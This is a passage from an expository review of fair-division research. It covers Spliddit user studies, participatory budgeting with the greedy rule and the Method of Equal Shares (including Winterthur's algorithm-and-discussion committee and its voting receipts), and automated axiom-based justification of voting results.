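| Group's result, initially fair (28) | 6.36 | 6.14 | 6.36 |
| Group's result, initially less fair (43) | 3.77 | 4.32 | 5.63 |

Splitting people this way exaggerates some of the changes in ratings, since those who start near the top have little room to rise and those near the bottom have little room to fall. Averaging over all 71 people avoids this problem. The explanation changed these averages little, from 5.4 to 5.2 for people's own result and from 4.8 to 5.0 for the group's. The adjustment phase then raised them clearly, to 6.0 and 5.9. For people who were satisfied at the start, though, the adjustment phase only reversed the drop that followed the explanation.

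Participants rated the standards and the table together, so the finding that the standards alone did not help is based on the interviews. In those, participants said the description of the algorithm helped them read the table but did not by itself make them trust the result.

The table made some people feel better about the division and others feel worse. Some had felt sorry for a member who got items they themselves disliked, and were relieved to see that this member had wanted them. One woman who had received the item she liked least decided that this was fair after seeing that she had given it 50 points and the other person had given it none. Others had got their first choice and assumed that everyone else had too, and were dismayed to find that their own total was much higher than somebody else's.

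Seeing the inputs also led twelve people to blame bad results on whoever had entered the points. They were sometimes right, but that conclusion is convenient for whoever runs the algorithm. Lee and colleagues suspect that their design encouraged it, since the table showed the members' numbers but none of the calculation.

Only five of the 23 groups (22%) changed the division. Ratings improved in the other groups too, so better divisions can't fully explain the improvement. Seventeen people said they had tried and failed to find a better division, which convinced them that the computed one was about as good as the items allowed. Forty-five said the discussion had helped them understand more deeply what others wanted. One participant learned that another wanted an item for her flight, and thought the other person should certainly have it.

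Hosseini raises two less flattering possible explanations. One is the "IKEA effect", the tendency to overvalue things that one has helped to make. The other is cognitive dissonance, since people who could have objected but didn't may prefer to believe that there was nothing to object to. Lee and colleagues themselves warn that an interactive tool can make a problem look harder than it is and so create an illusion of fairness.

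The experiment's design can't settle this because the adjustment phase always came last and combined solitary exploration, conversation and the power to change the result. A group that talked for just as long but had to accept the computed division would have shown how much that power mattered. No direct replication of the experiment seems to have been published since 2024.

### Why people override a fair division

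Many participants in both projects wanted everyone to get equal amounts. In Lee and Baykal's first study, about two-thirds thought the items, money or work had to be divided evenly to be fair, even when everyone's preferences had been satisfied. One told the interviewer that "it's nice that I got more I guess, but it's also not fair".

When the 2019 participants saw the table, many began to compare points instead of items, and 30 of them called uneven totals unfair. In such a table, Ann would look like the loser with 700 points to Ben's 900, although she got the one thing she badly wanted. Envy-freeness is defined so that nobody has to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. A row of totals encourages people to make that comparison, even though 100 points may not mean the same to two people.

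Altruism is harder to express in the input. Spliddit assumes that people want as many of their own points as possible, but some were happy to take less if somebody else had a good reason. In the chore study, 14 of the 53 people in discussion groups made compromises for the others. One washed the dishes because nobody else was likely to volunteer. Such offers depend on knowing what the others need, which people can't know when they enter their numbers on their own.

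The numbers participants entered were often poor measures of their preferences. Some people ranked the items and scaled the points to match, while others started from an equal split and adjusted it. Everyone had 1,000 points to distribute, including people who hardly cared what they got. For chores, participants had to say how many times they would rather do one task than do another once, and a strong dislike could produce an extreme figure that distorted everyone's share. The site also compared every chore with one randomly chosen baseline chore, which skewed the answers of people who felt strongly about the baseline.

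Ann's case shows how much the way people assign points can affect the division. Suppose she likes chocolate as much as before but puts 250 points on each item because she thinks that is polite. The highest product is now 500 × 600, so she gets the chocolate and one other snack. By her real preferences, her share has risen from 700 points to 800, while Ben has lost a snack worth 300 to him. Someone might do the same on purpose to get more, but Ann would risk losing the chocolate if Ben turned out to want it. Lee and Baykal found that participants who entered their points strategically didn't always get what they wanted, because they couldn't predict what others would enter.

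All three reasons concern choices that the guarantees don't settle or assumptions that they rest on. Ann and Ben can move from a split of one item and three to two items each without creating envy or waste, so a group that wants equal counts isn't necessarily being irrational. A generous change may lower the giver's total and even leave them with less than their maximin share. The proof of fairness then no longer applies, but it assumed that people are selfish, which the giver isn't.

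### How far the generosity goes

A newer experiment is less encouraging about altruism. In *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division*, Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2025) asked 150 online workers to imagine being one of four pirates dividing ten pieces of treasure. Each worker judged ten divisions. The researchers asked some workers whether their share was acceptable, and others whether they wanted to swap bundles with another pirate.

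When participants knew only their own values, they took 85% of their chances to gain from a swap (190 of 224). When they also saw what the bundles were worth to the others, they took 72% of the swaps that would help them and hurt the other pirate (134 of 187). They made only 7 of the 41 swaps that would have helped another pirate but left themselves worse off. Generosity was rare even though these workers earned a flat dollar whatever they chose. However, the other pirates were imaginary and couldn't give reasons, such as needing something for a flight. The two sets of results are compatible if people become generous mainly when someone in the room gives them a reason.

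In the pirate experiment, people were more likely to accept their share when they could see everyone's bundles, and less likely when they could also see how the others valued them. Lee and colleagues' participants already knew who had received what before the table appeared, so the table mainly added the others' values. That may be why their ratings of their own results fell slightly in the explanation phase.

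Fewer people counted as satisfied when offered a swap than when asked whether their share was acceptable. This is compatible with the finding that control raises perceived fairness. Hosseini and colleagues counted any wish to swap as a sign of unfairness, but a person can think a share is fair and still want a better one. The pirates could also swap without anyone's agreement, while the laboratory groups had to find a change that everyone would accept.

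Language models show even less of this generosity. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to a range of models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The models were more likely than people to insist on strict standards such as envy-freeness. They accepted far more swaps that benefited both sides than people did, but almost never accepted one that helped another pirate and left themselves worse off. GPT-5.6 Terra gave the same answer as its human counterpart 61% of the time, less often than Phi-4, a much smaller and older model (67%). Training two of the smaller models on the human answers mostly taught them to repeat the most common reply. If members of a group had such models divide things on their behalf, the models would probably insist on strict fairness and rarely give anything up for others.

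### Whether discussion lets the powerful win

One objection to letting groups change the result is that confident people will get their way. Some participants saw avoiding this as the main attraction of an algorithm. In Lee and Baykal's first study, nine people thought Spliddit fairer because it was objective. Fourteen valued it as a go-between when speaking openly would be awkward, such as when telling teammates that they had done less work.

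The chore study measured this kind of power by asking people whether they tended to lead discussions and how much influence they had in groups. Those who rated themselves as powerful found the group's result much fairer after discussion than after Spliddit. Those who rated themselves low saw little difference. So the people who thought discussion was fairer to the whole group were mostly those most able to dominate it.

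Power made no detectable difference to how people rated their own share after discussion, which suggests that confident members didn't simply take the best chores. Lee and Baykal suggest that leaders often volunteered for unpopular tasks and cared more about setting the terms than about gaining from them. But one participant who took the lead reported getting first pick of the chores, and a quiet one chose the dishes from what was left because sorting the trash looked worse. The ratings also can't rule out that quiet people were satisfied with less because they expected less. It would be better to compare who ended up with the unpleasant work, but the study doesn't report that.

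The 2019 design offers some protection. Everyone explored the division alone before the discussion, and the group started from the computed result rather than a proposal from its loudest member. Many participants then spoke up for whoever had the lowest total. If the computed division also stands unless everyone agrees to change it, a quiet member can refuse a bad deal without proposing a better one, though refusing in front of others may still be hard.

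Seeing the totals can also discourage people from speaking up. In one group, a member with a single item wanted to give it to someone who valued it more and was glad to have it. When a third member remarked that this would sharply lower the giver's total, the receiver became uncomfortable, and the group left the division unchanged. Eleven people found it hard to go against the totals, and seven found it hard to say they were unhappy when their own points suggested they should be content. One of the seven had received her second choice, and everyone could see that. Lee and colleagues suggest showing totals as circles of different sizes, so that people don't fixate on a gap of 50 points in 1,000.

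### From snacks to inheritances

Both projects recruited mainly on and around a university campus, and their small groups met once to divide snacks or an hour's chores. Few participants in the first study knew each other, and it is easy to be generous to strangers when little is at stake. Brothers dividing their parents' furniture have more at stake and a longer history, which could make them more generous or much less. Flatmates who divide chores every month would also learn how the algorithm responds and could adjust their points to exploit it.

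Spliddit's own records are useful for testing algorithms, but they don't show whether users kept a division, argued about it or traded items afterwards. *Putting Fair Division on the Map* (2025) used about 3,000 goods cases submitted by 2022, of which 1,847 had three people and six items. Many users were probably just trying the site out. *Efficient Fair Division with Minimal Sharing* (2019) found only 430 cases by February 2017 that users had created themselves instead of adapting the site's demonstration.

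Large groups also find it harder to revise the result together. The largest goods case on the site by 2018 involved ten siblings, who prepared a spreadsheet of their values for roughly 1,400 items. Ten people could not discuss that many items one by one, but they could run the algorithm on all of them and then discuss the few dozen that somebody minded losing. Thousands of residents could not hold such a discussion to revise a city's computed budget.

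## Sharing a budget by vote and by discussion

When thousands of residents decide how to spend public money, they have to do it mostly by voting. The usual method is *participatory budgeting*, in which residents propose projects, the city estimates the costs and draws up a list, and people vote for the projects they want. Porto Alegre in Brazil started the practice in 1989, and hundreds of cities now use it. The rule that turns the votes into a list of funded projects can determine whether most voters get any of the projects they voted for.

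Most cities use the *greedy rule*, which funds projects in order of votes, skipping any that cost more than the money left. *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (Nelissen, 2023) illustrates the rule's weakness with a town of four districts. North has 10,000 residents, East 9,900, South 9,800 and West 9,700. Everyone votes for all the projects in their own district and no others, and each district has proposed enough projects to use up the whole budget. Every northern project gets 10,000 votes, so the whole budget goes to North, which has only about a quarter of the voters.

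### How Equal Shares works

According to *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026), Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron introduced the Method of Equal Shares in 2021 to correct this problem. Suppose ten voters have a budget of 100 and can choose among three projects.

| Project | Cost | Supporters | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60 | voters 1 to 6 | 6 |
| B | 40 | voters 1 to 5 | 5 |
| C | 30 | voters 7 to 10 | 4 |

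The greedy rule funds A and B, which uses up the money and leaves four of the ten voters with nothing.

Equal Shares starts by giving each voter 10 in virtual money, which they can spend only on projects they voted for. A project is affordable if its supporters can pay for it between them. For each affordable project p, the rule finds the price q at which

c(p) = Σ min(q·uᵢ(p), bᵢ)

c(p) is the project's cost, uᵢ(p) is its value to voter i, bᵢ is the money voter i has left, and Σ is the sum over all voters. Each supporter pays q for every unit of value. Anyone who can't afford that pays whatever they have left, and the others pay more to make up the difference. The rule funds the project with the lowest q, deducts the payments and repeats until no remaining project is affordable.

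The voters in this example only ticked boxes, so the value of a tick has to be assumed. Nelissen uses the project's cost, which assumes that a project costing twice as much is worth twice as much to its supporters. A then has a q of 1/6, because each of its six supporters pays 10 for something worth 60 to them. B has a q of 1/5 and C has a q of 1/4. The rule funds A first, which leaves voters 1 to 6 with no money. B's remaining supporters can't pay for it, although it got more votes than C. Voters 7 to 10 pay 7.5 each for C, and 10 stays unspent.

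If each tick counts as 1 instead, q is the price per supporter: 10 for A, 8 for B and 7.5 for C. The rule now funds C and then B, which leaves A's supporters with 20 between them, too little to cover A's cost of 60. A, the most popular project, goes unfunded, 30 stays unspent, and voter 6, who wanted only A, gets nothing. Equal Shares therefore has an implicit objective, like the committee's program at the start, and whoever runs the vote has to choose it.

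Either version gives voters 7 to 10 a project. This is the aim of *proportionality*, the principle that a group of like-minded voters should decide a share of the result that matches its size. The formal guarantee, "extended justified representation up to one project", is narrower and covers any group whose combined shares would pay for a set of projects that all its members support. The result must give at least one member as much value as that set would, or more than that set would if one project were added to the result. Voters 7 to 10 have 40 together and could buy C for 30, but the greedy result gives them nothing, so it doesn't meet the guarantee. The guarantee doesn't cover voter 6, who can't afford A alone.

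### Who paid for what, and the money left over

Every Equal Shares result comes with a record of what each voter paid for. Computer scientists call a result *priceable* if voters given equal amounts of virtual money, to spend only on projects they value, could afford exactly the funded projects. The greedy result in the example isn't priceable. Voters 1 to 6 would need nearly 17 each to pay for A and B. If everyone had that much, C's four supporters would have almost 67 between them, and there would be no explanation for why C, which costs 30, wasn't funded. When a result is priceable, a city can take an outcome explanation directly from the calculation by telling residents who paid for each project and who had no money left.

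The unspent money is more awkward, since few cities want to hand back part of a budget that residents were supposed to spend. Suppose voters 7 and 8 support a fourth project, D, which costs 10. If value equals cost, they each have 2.5 left after paying for C, so they can't afford D even though the city has exactly 10 left.

Nelissen tests two ways to spend the remainder. The simpler one uses the greedy rule, which funds D because nothing else fits. But in a real vote, this can give the leftovers to the largest bloc. The other increases everyone's virtual money a little at a time and reruns Equal Shares from the beginning each time, stopping before the projects cost more than the real budget. With 12.5 each, voters 7 and 8 can each pay 7.5 for C and 5 for D. The rule then funds A, C and D, which cost exactly 100. *Streamlining Equal Shares* (2025) favours this kind of increase because voters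 keep equal power and the rule becomes no harder to understand. Increasing the virtual money doesn't always use up the budget, so Nelissen finishes with the greedy rule if anything else fits.

Another option, from *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World* (Fairstein, Benadè and Gal, 2023), is to treat every voter as if they get at least a little value from every project. Voters can then help pay for projects they didn't choose. This spends more of the budget but weakens the idea that voters pay only for what they support.

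### What cities gain and give up

Nelissen applied Equal Shares to the votes from 35 participatory budgets in Amsterdam between 2019 and 2022. The median budget was €250,000, with 3,218 voters and 34 projects. Equal Shares allocated 17% of the money differently from the greedy rule when the greedy rule was used to spend the leftovers, and 21% when the program first increased the virtual budgets. It funded more and cheaper projects. It also spread satisfaction more evenly among voters, though total satisfaction was slightly lower. It did not significantly improve how closely spending on each category, such as youth or green space, matched people's votes.

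The results of Equal Shares also seem to depend less than greedy results on which ballot people use and how many of them vote. Fairstein and colleagues had just over 1,800 online participants vote on projects in an imaginary city, using six kinds of ballot. Equal Shares funded almost the same projects whichever ballot people used, and counting only a quarter to a half of the votes rarely changed the outcome. The greedy results varied much more. The stability of Equal Shares could be useful because turnout is often very low, and was only 1 to 3% in some Chicago votes. However, the experiment left out voters by sampling, and residents who don't vote may want different things from those who do.

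Several cities have used Equal Shares for real decisions, including Wieliczka and Świecie in Poland, Assen in the Netherlands, and Aarau and Winterthur in Switzerland. Aarau's vote was open to immigrants and to young people from about 15. It had a budget of CHF 50,000 and drew 1,703 voters, according to *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025). Equal Shares funded 17 of the 33 projects, with at least one in every district, while the greedy rule would have funded seven. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* reports that those seven would all have been citywide projects or in the central district.

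However, Aarau's third most popular project lost. In *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?*, Maharjan, Majumdar and Pournaras (2024) studied what cities give up in this way by comparing the two rules on 345 votes in which the organisers had labelled each project by area. Equal Shares moved money away from public space (7 percentage points of the budget on average), urban greenery (6 points) and public transport and roads (5 points). Culture, education and welfare gained. The share of requested money that welfare projects received rose by 25 points.

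Infrastructure had received more than its share under the greedy rule, so part of this shift is a correction. But some projects can't be scaled down. Buying three benches may please more people than funding a third of a cycle bridge, and a city that needs the bridge to meet its climate targets may have to pay for it from another budget. Maharjan and colleagues counted labels and costs, so their study can't show how much good any project did.

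Both this comparison and the one in Amsterdam reran old votes. The organisers of all 345 votes had used the greedy rule, and people might have proposed cheaper projects or voted differently if they had known the organisers would use Equal Shares. There is some evidence of this from Aarau and Wieliczka, which planned their votes around Equal Shares. Their losses in public space, greenery and sport were smaller than the reruns would suggest.

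### A slider for how much the algorithm decides

Winterthur combined the method with discussion. Since 2022 a local foundation has given a committee of residents drawn by lot about CHF 400,000 a year to distribute among cultural projects. In the first two rounds, the committee decided everything by discussion, first in small groups and then all together. For 2024 the organisers brought in researchers to add an algorithm. Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, report on the system they helped to build.

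1. The committee received 134 applications and shortlisted 56. In March 2024 members voted online for the projects they approved of.
2. On 13 April, 35 members met and looked at a screen with a slider that ran from CHF 0 to CHF 380,000. The slider set the budget for Equal Shares, and the screen highlighted the projects that would win with that amount.
3. The members agreed to let the algorithm allocate half the money, CHF 190,000, which funded 18 projects.
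4. They split into random groups to consider vetoing any of these projects or reducing its grant.
5. For the other half, members worked in small groups that the researchers had formed from the online votes. Each group ranked five projects, and a Borda count combined the rankings. The projects with the most points won until the money ran out.

None of the groups vetoed a project, but the committee halved the grant for an online calendar of cultural events, from CHF 18,000 to CHF 9,000. The discussion rounds then added 17 projects, ten of which would not have won if the online votes had also decided that half of the budget. (A later paper on the committee swaps the figures, with 17 projects chosen by the algorithm and 18 by discussion, but Yang and Bachmann's list of the projects chosen by discussion has 17 entries.) The discussion half also ended in a greedy count, which used the groups' points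 instead of votes.

In the food-sharing experiments, people could change a computed result. Winterthur's members could also decide how much of the money to distribute by algorithm. One member liked having half distributed automatically and the rest discussed in detail. Another thought the algorithm gave equal weight to people who speak less. Spliddit's users gave the same reason, among others, for preferring a machine.

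In the survey afterwards, 62% of respondents called Equal Shares very fair and 23% somewhat fair. Nobody had seen another rule in use, so these ratings can't show that the committee would have liked the greedy rule less. *Streamlining Equal Shares* cites an earlier experiment in which voters consistently found the results of Equal Shares fairer.

Yang and Bachmann calculated what the greedy rule would have done with the same votes and budget of CHF 190,000. Equal Shares funded more projects and spread the money slightly more evenly across the voters, with a Gini index of 0.14 instead of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. The greedy rule would also have spread the money fairly evenly, perhaps because a few dozen people who each approve many projects seldom end up with nothing. A city divided into districts has more to gain from Equal Shares.

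It is also unclear how freely the members chose to split the money in half. The organisers had set 50:50 as the default, and the committee considered other splits but kept it. In the survey, 81% wanted the same split in future rounds, 15% wanted more voting and 3% wanted more discussion, but people may have approved of the default because they had just used it. The next year's committee is a somewhat better test because each member proposed a split online. The proposed share for group judgement ranged from 20% to 80%, with a mean of 49.5% and a median of 50%. This range makes it less likely that the slider's starting position fully explains the even split, though half is also the obvious answer for anyone without a strong view.

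### How a changed grant can undo proportionality

If a group cuts a grant in half after the vote, the amounts charged to the project's supporters no longer match what the project receives. In the example with ten voters, Equal Shares funds A and C, and C's supporters pay 7.5 each. If the group then decides that C can manage with 15 instead of 30, its supporters have still paid the full price. The 15 saved and the 10 already left over give the group 25 to spend, and if it decides by majority, voters 1 to 6 can put the money into another project of their own.

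If the group had cut C's cost before running the rule, C's supporters would have paid only 3.75 each and kept 6.25. Voters 7 and 8 could then have afforded D, which they couldn't before. The order matters because a cut made after the rule has run gives the saving to the majority instead of to C's supporters.

Yang and Bachmann recognise the problem and suggest settling the grants before the calculation, but they note that members would then have to examine the budgets of all the shortlisted projects instead of just the 18 winners. A simpler remedy would be to rerun the program after every cut, though a project the group has just approved could then drop out. In 2024 the committee changed one grant by CHF 9,000, so the distortion can't have been large. A group that changed half of its grants would have little reason to still call the result proportional.

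### Giving shared criteria money to spend

The organisers were dissatisfied with the 2024 round for other reasons, according to *Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025). Scheurer was one of the organisers. Because the algorithm had already funded the most popular projects, the committee barely discussed them and spent its time on borderline cases. Some members also didn't know whether to support what they liked or what they thought was good for the city.

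The 2025 round gave members both roles and combined the results in a single calculation. The committee had 38 members. At a workshop in November 2024 they agreed on eight "impact fields", each describing something they wanted the money to achieve. They then distributed points among the fields online, which produced these weights:

| Impact field | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Curiosity and learning | 19% |
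| Community and connection | 18% |
| Public space and accessibility | 15% |
| Emotional impact | 13% |
| Support for newcomers to the cultural scene | 11% |
| Audience creativity | 10% |
| Nature and environment | 9% |
| Tradition and history | 6% |

The fields counted in the calculation as extra voters with their own money. If B is the total budget and r is the share set aside for the fields, each of the n members gets (1 − r)B/n, and a field with weight w gets rBw divided by the sum of the weights. With CHF 380,000, r at one half and 36 members present, each member had about CHF 5,300 in virtual money. The field of curiosity and learning had about CHF 36,000, and tradition and history had about CHF 11,000.

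On 1 March 2025 the members spent the morning in groups that each judged projects by a single field. Everyone served in two groups. Groups for fields with more weight had more members and more points to give. In the afternoon, each member divided 20 points of their own among at least three projects.

The program turns the points into a score between 0 and 1 from each backer (a member or a field) for each project. A backer's support for a project is this score multiplied by the money the backer has left. A project is affordable if its total support is at least its cost. The program funds the affordable project with the most support, charges the backers in proportion to their support, and repeats. The original method instead picks the project with the lowest price per unit of value. Yang and Scheurer leave open whether the result is still strictly proportional, since the fields have unequal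 budgets and discussion shaped the weights. The program guarantees that no backer spends more than it has.

A *voting receipt* records the payments. Suppose a project costs CHF 9,000 and has support worth CHF 12,000 from members and CHF 6,000 from two fields. It is affordable, and members pay two-thirds of the cost, so the project's receipt shows CHF 6,000 from members and CHF 3,000 from the fields. Each member and each field also gets a receipt listing the projects their money funded. A member whose favourite lost can check whether their money went to other projects. One real winner was a puppet theatre's plan to tour the neighbourhoods by bicycle, for CHF 14,893. It received 37 points from 17 members and 26 from the field groups, and neither source would have been enough alone.

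The committee funded 43 of 121 applications for CHF 378,901. (SKKG's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, gives CHF 379,401.) The committee could also reduce a request by up to 20% and often did, so the concern about changed grants still applies. A greedy count using members' points alone would have funded 35 projects, with an average grant of CHF 10,855. Using group points alone, it would have funded 33, with an average of CHF 11,476. The committee's average grant was CHF 8,812.

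Yang and Scheurer also report that the funded projects matched the impact fields better, with a total score of 86.0 against 71.0 and 68.5 for the two greedy lists. The score adds up the fields that members had linked to each project beforehand, so a longer list tends to score higher. The average score per project is about 2 on all three lists. The method funded more projects, but these figures don't show that its projects were more suitable.

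### What members did and what they understood

Of the 36 members at the workshop, 32 answered a survey. Twenty-two were satisfied with their opportunities to take part in the selection, eight were fairly satisfied and two were fairly dissatisfied. Members disagreed about whether individuals or groups had more influence, and one felt that individual voices got a little lost beside the fields. Even so, most thought the money should be split about equally between individuals and groups. Members who felt that groups had dominated did not want noticeably less money for groups.

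Ten members said the algorithm had affected their decisions, seven gave mixed or uncertain answers and 15 said it had not. Some took points away from projects that already had plenty of support from the groups. One ignored projects that had no chance. Others were relieved because they no longer felt they had to get everything right and fair by themselves.

The morning's group results influenced how members voted in the afternoon. A project was more likely to get a member's points if it had done well in one of that member's own groups or if many other groups had supported it. An increase of one standard deviation in support from other groups multiplied the odds by 2.94, while the same increase in the member's own online rating from before the workshop multiplied them by 1.69. When a project had received more group support than its online ratings would predict, members were less likely to add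 points (a factor of 0.38), apparently because they thought it would win anyway.

Members saw the groups' results before they voted, so the half of the budget meant for personal preferences partly repeated the groups' judgements or compensated for them. This weakens the separation between the two roles. Yang and Scheurer think showing the results first may suit cultural funding, where people can learn from one another. For decisions where independent opinions matter more, they suggest hiding the results until everyone has voted.

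A project's cost had no detectable effect on whether members supported it. Yang and Scheurer suggest that members may have trusted the algorithm to take care of the budget. But one member reported that some people hadn't realised that small projects needed fewer points than large ones, and had distributed their points somewhat arbitrarily. This misunderstanding would produce the same data as trust in the algorithm.

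The organisers explained the results only briefly, at the end of a long day, and members went through the table and receipts quickly. One said the results were hard to follow. Another wanted to know how the program decided what to fund and how much the individual votes and the fields counted. A third hadn't fully understood the algorithm but felt that a lot of thought had gone into it. Such trust makes a process run smoothly, but it comes from the organisers' good reputation and would be just as strong if the calculation contained a mistake. The receipts allow members to check the result, but there is little evidence that many did.

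SKKG reports that a fifth round began in autumn 2025, and the foundation has approved further rounds. No results from 2026 seem to have been published, so it isn't known whether members understood the method better with more time or clearer instructions.

### Quality, need and judging for others

Equal Shares treats a vote as a claim on part of the money, which makes sense if people vote for what they want. If four in ten voters want music and six want theatre, a 40:60 split is a reasonable compromise. Many of Winterthur's members saw their task differently. The foundation's evaluation of the first three rounds, *Partizipativ fördern. Gemeinsam lernen* (Stauffiger, 2025), found that some asked what the city needed and saw themselves as standing in for its residents. Others went by personal criteria or gut feeling, and many consulted the jointly written criteria only when in doubt.

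A vote about what the city needs is partly a judgement that can be right or wrong. If six members think that a festival's budget is realistic and four think it will collapse, dividing the money 60:40 doesn't help them find out who is right, so they should look at the budget together. The 2024 procedure made this less likely for the most popular projects, which won without much discussion. In 2025 the groups looked at projects before voting, but spent much of the morning reading applications they hadn't seen before.

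Proportionality also doesn't measure quality. Most of the artists in Stauffiger's evaluation saw the lay committee as a useful addition to other funders, but a few criticised its lack of expertise, and one called it a lottery. A committee member worried that agreeing on common criteria would favour average projects over bold ones. In the surveys of the 2023 and 2024 committees, 62% of members were satisfied with the projects selected, 38% were fairly satisfied and nobody was dissatisfied. One member was still unhappier than expected and couldn't see why some of the projects had won. A receipt would have shown who paid for those projects, but not their merits.

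Equal Shares protects groups according to their size, so a small group with the most urgent need may get little protection. Suppose a wheelchair ramp costs 10% of a city's budget and 3% of the voters need it. Their shares cover only 30% of the cost, so the ramp depends on other people's votes, as it would under the greedy rule.

The shares are also equal only among those who take part. About one in eight of the people invited to the 2024 committee accepted, and its members were more active in culture than the average Swiss resident. The 2025 committee had a median age of 52. Its impact fields did fund interests that members might not have had, such as support for artists at the start of their careers. But the members chose to give newcomers 11% of the fields' money, and the newcomers who applied for it had no say in the weights.

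## Explaining why an option won or lost

A committee member who asks why a project won may want to know how the voting rule selected it, or may want a reason to accept the result. A voting receipt explains how the rule selected the project but gives no reason to accept the rule. Computer scientists who study voting have tried to justify results by deriving them from axioms that the group already accepts.

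### An argument in three steps

Suppose a committee of three has money for one project, and each member ranks the options.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | library | library | garden |
| Second | playground | playground | playground |
| Third | garden | garden | library |

The winner depends on the voting rule. A Borda count gives the library 4 points, the playground 3 and the garden 2, so the library wins. Under the veto rule, the playground wins because the fewest people rank it last. If the chair tells member 3 that the library won under the Borda count, member 3 can ask why the committee didn't use the veto rule.

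Cailloux and Endriss (2016), in *Arguing about Voting Rules*, propose a dialogue in which a program presents one small step at a time for agreement. The dialogue for these ballots goes as follows.

1. Imagine that only member 1 had voted. The library should win, because the only voter put it first.
2. Imagine that only members 2 and 3 had voted. Their rankings are exact opposites, so all three options should tie.
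3. Now put the two imaginary votes together, which gives the real one. Members 2 and 3 produced a tie, so member 1's vote should decide, and the library wins.

Each step applies an axiom to a particular case. Step 1 uses *faithfulness*, which requires that a lone voter gets their favourite. Step 2 uses *cancellation*, which requires that all options tie if every pair is tied head to head. Step 3 uses *reinforcement*, which requires that if two separate groups of voters have some winners in common, exactly those options win when the groups vote together.

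Anyone who agrees to all three steps has to accept the library, even if they don't know what a Borda count is. Those who disagree can point to the step they reject.

Reinforcement is more contentious than it looks here, because in larger votes it can conflict with the *Condorcet principle*, which holds that an option should win if a majority prefers it to each of the others. Suppose three of five members rank the library first, the playground second and the garden third, and the other two rank the playground first, the garden second and the library third. The library beats each rival by 3 to 2, but the playground wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6. A program justifying the Borda result would have to persuade three of the five members to give up their first choice.

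Cailloux and Endriss want a program to handle such objections too. It could answer this one with an example from the theorist Peter Fishburn, which has 101 voters and nine options. One option beats every other by at least 51 votes to 50, although nobody ranks it first and 19 people rank it last. Another is ranked first by 50 people and never comes lower than fifth. Many people would choose the second option, which is a reason to doubt the Condorcet principle. The committee members can agree about their own three ballots without settling this dispute, because the program asks them only about particular cases. But their agreement doesn't commit them to the same axioms in the next vote.

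### Finding the argument by computer

The original method worked only for Borda winners. Boixel and Endriss (2020), in *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving*, turned it into a search that can use any list of axioms. They define a justification as having two parts. The *normative basis* is the set of axioms it appeals to, which must come from a list that the audience accepts. The *explanation* is a set of particular cases of those axioms that together rule out every other result, with no unnecessary cases.

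At least one voting rule must also satisfy all the axioms in the normative basis. Otherwise the program could justify any winner, because contradictory axioms imply anything. Boixel and Endriss prove that, under this condition, the same set of axioms can never justify two different results for the same ballots. Two different sets of axioms can still justify different results for those ballots.

The search works by trying to prove the opposite of what the group wants to justify:

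1. The program lists every vote that some or all of the members could have cast. Three voters and three options give 342 possible votes: 18 by one member alone, 108 by two members and 216 by all three.
2. It treats the result of each vote as an unknown with seven possible values, which are the three single winners, the three two-way ties and the three-way tie.
3. It writes out every case of every axiom as a constraint on these unknowns. One constraint is that the library wins if member 1 votes alone and ranks it first.
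4. It adds the constraint that the library is not the sole winner of the actual vote.
5. It asks a constraint solver, a general program for such puzzles, whether all the constraints can hold at once. If they can't, the solver looks for a *minimal unsatisfiable subset*, a set of constraints that contradict one another but would stop doing so if any one were removed.
6. It takes out the constraint from step 4 and checks that some voting rule satisfies the axioms behind the others. If so, the remaining constraints are the explanation.

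For the committee's ballots, the solver can find a subset of four constraints. Three are the steps of the dialogue, and the fourth is the false assumption that the library didn't win alone.

Boixel and Endriss tried seven axioms on all 216 ways that three people can rank three options. In 204 of them, one option beats both others head to head, and the Condorcet principle immediately justifies choosing it. Without that principle, their program could still justify the same winner in 168 of these cases. In the other 12, the majority preferences form a cycle, and the program could justify only a three-way tie.

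It never found a justification for any other single winner. The playground therefore has no justification under these seven axioms, although the veto rule elects it and Boixel and Endriss consider it a reasonable choice. A group that wants to avoid anyone's last choice would have to add an axiom for that, so whoever chooses the axioms influences which results the group can defend.

A justification can also be useful before the decision. Boixel and Endriss imagine colleagues who want to reach agreement by discussion and take a straw poll now and then. After each poll, the program shows which proposals it could justify and from which axioms, to inform their discussion. They also suggest that a group could rank its axioms and always adopt the result with the best justification. This resembles Voting by Axioms and probably shares a weakness that Abramowitz and Mattei found there. The group may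 cite an axiom in one decision and violate it in the next.

The first version of the program was too slow for a live discussion, taking between 5 and 30 minutes on a desktop computer to find all the justifications for one result with three voters and three options. Nardi, Boixel and Endriss (2022), in *A Graph-Based Algorithm for the Automated Justification of Collective Decisions*, found that writing out the constraints took most of the effort. Their program first looks for a justification using only the constraints that concern the actual vote. If it finds none, it adds the constraints that link the actual vote to other votes, then those that link these to further votes, and so on. It also skips constraints that follow from others and stores common combinations of steps as single steps.

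With three options and up to 12 voters, the new program needed about a second on average and never more than 26 seconds. With four options and eight voters with random rankings, it took 156 seconds on average and just over nine minutes in the slowest case. It justified a result in 61% to 93% of the four-option cases, depending on the number of voters and the source of the ballots. Nardi and colleagues limited how far it could search, so some of the remaining cases may have justifications that it didn't find.

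Every winner that the program justified was also the Borda winner. This is unsurprising because, as Nardi and colleagues point out, their six axioms closely resemble those that define the Borda count. A committee using these axioms would therefore in practice be defending the Borda count, even if nobody mentioned it.

*Automated justification of collective decisions* (Endriss, 2022) announced a public version, which went online in May 2022 and asked users to rate the justifications they saw. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) combined constraint solving with language models to explain why an optimiser chose one result over another.

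### How long the explanation has to be

For the Borda count, a city can build the argument by following a fixed procedure, without having to search through all the ways thousands of residents might have voted, which would be infeasible. Peters, Procaccia and colleagues (2020) prove in *Explainable Voting* that the number of steps grows at most with the square of the number of options and doesn't depend on the number of voters.

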